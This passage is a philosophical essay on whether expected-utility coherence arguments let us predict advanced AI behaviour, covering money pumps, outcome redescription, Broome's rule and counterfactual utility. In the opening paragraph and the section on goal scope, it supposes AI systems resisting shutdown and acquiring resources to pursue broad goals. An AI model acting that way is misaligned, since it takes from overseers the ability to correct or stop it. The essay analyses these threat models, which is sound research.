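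A robot that merely twitches is very different from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The second robot might resist being switched off, or collect spare parts so it could twitch for longer. Both maximise the expected value of some utility function, so knowing that an AI system does this doesn't tell us which robot it resembles. Bales concludes that Informativeness is false unless we limit the utility functions we may attribute to a system.

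He adds that we also have to limit the system's beliefs. A system that wants only to stay dry and walks into a storm without an umbrella maximises expected utility if it is certain the rain is about to stop.

### States, histories and a dilemma

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers preferences over states of the world at a single instant and preferences over trajectories, meaning whole courses of events from beginning to end. If an agent with preferences over trajectories pays for a circular journey like Yudkowsky's at $50 a ride, it may prefer round trips to staying at home. No series of choices by such an agent could count as inconsistent.

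Since Yudkowsky counts the journey as a waste, Ngo infers that he has states in mind. But no theorem requires a utility function to be about states, and many ordinary goals are not. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not be enough to determine whether she has succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Someone who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

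The round trip can be consistent even with a utility function over states. The traveller returns older, with new memories, and may be sunburnt, so the final state differs from the first. We would normally ignore such differences, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them. Ngo has since added that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

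The exploitation argument therefore faces a dilemma. If we describe outcomes in full detail, no agent violates the axioms and no trade has to count as a loss, since the agent with the fruit paid three pennies to get what it wanted when it wanted it. Coarser descriptions let the money pumps work, but only against agents that don't care about the details we left out. The argument then needs a separate reason to think that advanced AI won't care about those details.

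Defenders of the argument appeal to how developers train AI systems. Training that scores a delivery van on where its parcels end up and how much fuel it uses will penalise driving in circles. This is a good reason to expect few pointless circles from that van, but it depends on what the developers chose to score, and they would score a tour bus differently.

### Distinctions that are rational to draw

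The philosopher John Broome offered a way out of the dilemma in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. On his view, we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering.

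Maurice's preferences form a circle if staying at home is the same outcome whether he turned down the mountains or Rome, but not if these are two different outcomes. Broome's rule permits the distinction if avoiding cowardice gives Maurice a good reason to care about the difference. Otherwise, Maurice violates Transitivity. The rule also permits Gustafsson's redescription of the case of the mother with one treat, because it is rational to care whether a child got the treat fairly.

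The Allais pump is a harder case. Suppose an agent dreads getting nothing after turning down a certain £1m, and has these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| £5m | 12 |
| £1m | 10 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, after turning down a certain £1m | −20 |

Suppose £1m has a utility of 10, £5m has 12 and winning nothing has 0, but winning nothing after turning down a certain £1m has −20. The certain £1m then has an expected utility of 10, while a 10/11 chance of £5m has (10 × 12 − 20)/11, or about 9.1. A 10% chance of £5m has an expected utility of 1.2, while an 11% chance of £1m has 1.1. With the outcomes described this way, one utility function fits both Allais preferences.

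In the trader's tree, refusing both offers gives the agent a 10% chance of £5m and a 1% chance of the outcome it dreads, for a score of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Taking the £1m at the second offer scores 1.1. Paying £100 at the start gives it the 10% chance of £5m without the dread, which scores 1.2 minus whatever £100 is worth to it. If £100 is worth less than 0.1, the agent pays, as it did before. But the £100 now removes a risk it cares about, so it is no longer paying for something it could have kept for free. Whether the trader has exploited the agent depends on whether the fourth outcome counts as distinct, which under Broome's rule depends on whether the dread is rational.

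This rule gives the axioms content when we are judging people, but it doesn't tell us much about machines. A developer could build a system that values a banana at nine o'clock and a carrot at ten for no reason. Under Broome's rule its preferences would be circular, but the system would have lost nothing by its own standards. It would therefore have no incentive to change its preferences, and we couldn't rely on the exploitation argument to predict that it would. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know which distinctions it makes, whether or not it should make them.

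Philosophers also disagree about how good a strategy redescription is in general. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021), Baccelli and Mongin examine how well it handles Allais preferences, ambiguity aversion, and cases from Amartya Sen that challenge the idea that we can explain every choice by comparing options in pairs. They also discuss the first two in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), where they note that Richard Bradley largely endorses the strategy.

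Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on work by Mongin and Baccelli, would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. He reports that they consider this "utterly unpractical" for regret, and allows that they may be right. The alternative is to define utility only over material goods and change the rule for combining utilities with probabilities. A forecaster can use either method, as long as it reflects what the system cares about.

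### Preferences about what would have happened

A recent dispute in statistics depends on the same choice between descriptions. A counterfactual utility function scores a decision by both what happens and what would have happened under the alternatives. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm might use one. If a patient dies from an experimental drug but would have survived on the standard treatment, the doctor counts this as worse than a death on the standard treatment that the drug would have prevented.

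Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to two criticisms of such functions. The first comes from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who in 2025 described a game of Russian roulette with two guns. The first gun kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. The player's utility is 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have been fatal, 0.5 for surviving with the second when the first would have been fatal, and 0 otherwise. If the two guns are independent, they score:

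- first gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42
- second gun: 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42

The player should therefore choose the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that counterfactual utilities can lead to nonsense, including money pumps, because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In the second criticism, Sawant and Stensrud (2026) argued that these utilities can violate Transitivity.

Koch and colleagues reply that the critics describe outcomes incompletely. A complete outcome includes the decision, its result, and the result that each alternative would have had. If preferences are about lotteries over these larger outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies, and anyone who maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms. The violations appear only if we describe outcomes solely by what actually happened.

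They also argue that a choice involving the same probabilities can be reasonable in other cases. Suppose a judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, and the defendant has a 5/6 chance of avoiding rearrest after release and a 6/7 chance with bail. If the results of release and bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who considers harm done by the state much worse than a failure to prevent crime might choose release.

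Their treatment of Transitivity uses three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

The decision-maker wants only to get a higher number than the rejected lottery would have given. A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, so the preferences form a circle. On the larger space, A chosen over B is a different option from A chosen over C. The first wins with probability 5/9 and the second with probability 4/9. Of the six options of this kind, three tie at the top and three tie at the bottom, so the preferences no longer form a circle.

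Koch and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover trades, so it leaves open whether someone could make money from this decision-maker. Suppose she holds A, and a trader offers her C, then B, then A, for a penny each time. If she considers only the two lotteries in front of her, and will pay a penny for a better chance of beating the one she rejects, she ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. The trader has exploited her if outcomes are described coarsely, but under the fine description she has exchanged "A chosen over C" for "A chosen over B", which she may well think worth three pennies.

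If she instead compares each lottery with both of the others from the start, each beats 5/9 + 4/9 = 1 rival on average, so she is indifferent and won't pay anything. Koch and colleagues show that an agent that compares every available lottery with all the others in this way always ranks them transitively, although its preference between two of them can depend on a third.

This result is also hard to use in the exploitation argument because it involves options that a trader can't offer. Nobody can offer a direct choice between "A chosen over B" and "C chosen over B", because whoever took C would have turned down A. The framework also requires decision-makers to rank policies that depend on what would happen under every alternative, and nobody could carry out such policies in practice. A trader can't punish inconsistent preferences about options that the trader can't offer. Enlarging the space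 of outcomes thus preserves the axioms but removes some of the trades that might have given an AI system a reason to satisfy them.

Koch and colleagues also identify the extra axiom that restores ordinary utility functions. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that involve the same decision and background facts and give the same chances for what actually happens, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. This axiom restricts what an agent cares about, and an agent that violates it need not lose anything it values.

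In their view, statisticians shouldn't prescribe anyone's utility function or the outcomes it covers. That is reasonable advice for someone who can ask a doctor or a judge what matters to them. A forecaster predicting an AI system that doesn't exist yet has nobody to ask, so they need other evidence for limiting the outcomes.

### Limits from simplicity and training

Bales suggests that we might expect advanced AI to have relatively simple utility functions, perhaps because simple ones take less computation or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, instead applies simplicity to the observer's model, proposing that we should treat a system as an expected utility maximiser only if that predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a mechanical description does.

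A program could predict the twitching robot by repeatedly printing "twitch". A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which action would have exactly the consequences of twitching would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is usually easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by computing its next move by hand. The comparison depends partly on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language alters it by at most a fixed amount.

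Shah replied that using this to argue that AI is dangerous would prove too much. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptop by imagining that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse pursues goals without being dangerous, and that danger increases with how powerfully the system optimises. Another commenter objected that to find out whether the model fits a proposed AI system, we would first have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

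Simplicity may not identify a single goal either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about inferring people's preferences when we don't know how rational they are. Favouring simpler models doesn't exclude the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Someone who wants high numbers and always picks the highest behaves exactly like someone who wants low numbers but always picks the highest by mistake. Both hypotheses predict the same familiar choices, so the problem is less serious for predicting what people will do than for giving them what they want. It becomes a problem for prediction again if the system changes, because correcting the mistake would make the second person start picking low numbers.

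Training could provide more direct evidence. If advanced AI descends from current methods, Bales thinks that research on those methods may reveal what utility functions to expect. The form of the reward is one clue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual rewards in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state, can't express preferences about stretches of time, such as the author's wish for a thousand years of readers. Other formalisms can describe sequences of events. If a developer uses the usual kind of reward, we therefore have some reason to describe the system's goals in terms of states, though its preferences may not match its reward.

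Bales also considers the scope of a system's goals. A utility function that gives 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many, gives a system reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. One that covers only the current game gives it much less reason to protect itself once the game is over. The axioms are compatible with either goal, so the expected utility model would support Omohundro's warning about the chess robot only if we first showed that advanced AI will have goals of broad scope.

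### Whether the goals do all the work

Bales therefore suggests that we might learn more from knowing an AI system's goals than from the expected utility model. For example, one chess program might maximise its expected number of wins. A second might also aim to win, but have Allais preferences about how many games it wins. A third might maximise its expected number of losses. If someone offers them free computing power that would help them play better, the first two will use it to win and the third will use it to lose. The first and third satisfy all four axioms, but for most purposes the first is much more like the second.

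Bales would still use the model, but alongside game theory, models from cognitive science, and looser ideas of goal-directed behaviour, and he expects all of them to be limited. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly find expected utility only weakly informative about AI behaviour, and suggest studying the mechanisms inside AI systems and the economic and evolutionary pressures on them.

Still, the axioms rule out some behaviour once we know which outcomes a system distinguishes, even if we don't know how it ranks them. If it distinguishes ten outcomes and strictly prefers one outcome in each of the 45 pairs, only 3,628,800 of the 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of preference fit a ranking, or about one in ten million.

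The axioms are more useful when we know more about an agent's goal. Suppose we know that a chess program cares only about how many games it wins, and we see it choose ten certain wins over a 10/11 chance of fifty. We can't work out from its goal alone whether it would prefer an 11% chance of ten wins or a 10% chance of fifty. But if it maximises expected utility, it must prefer the 11% chance of ten. That prediction could fail if the program also minds winning nothing after turning down ten certain wins.
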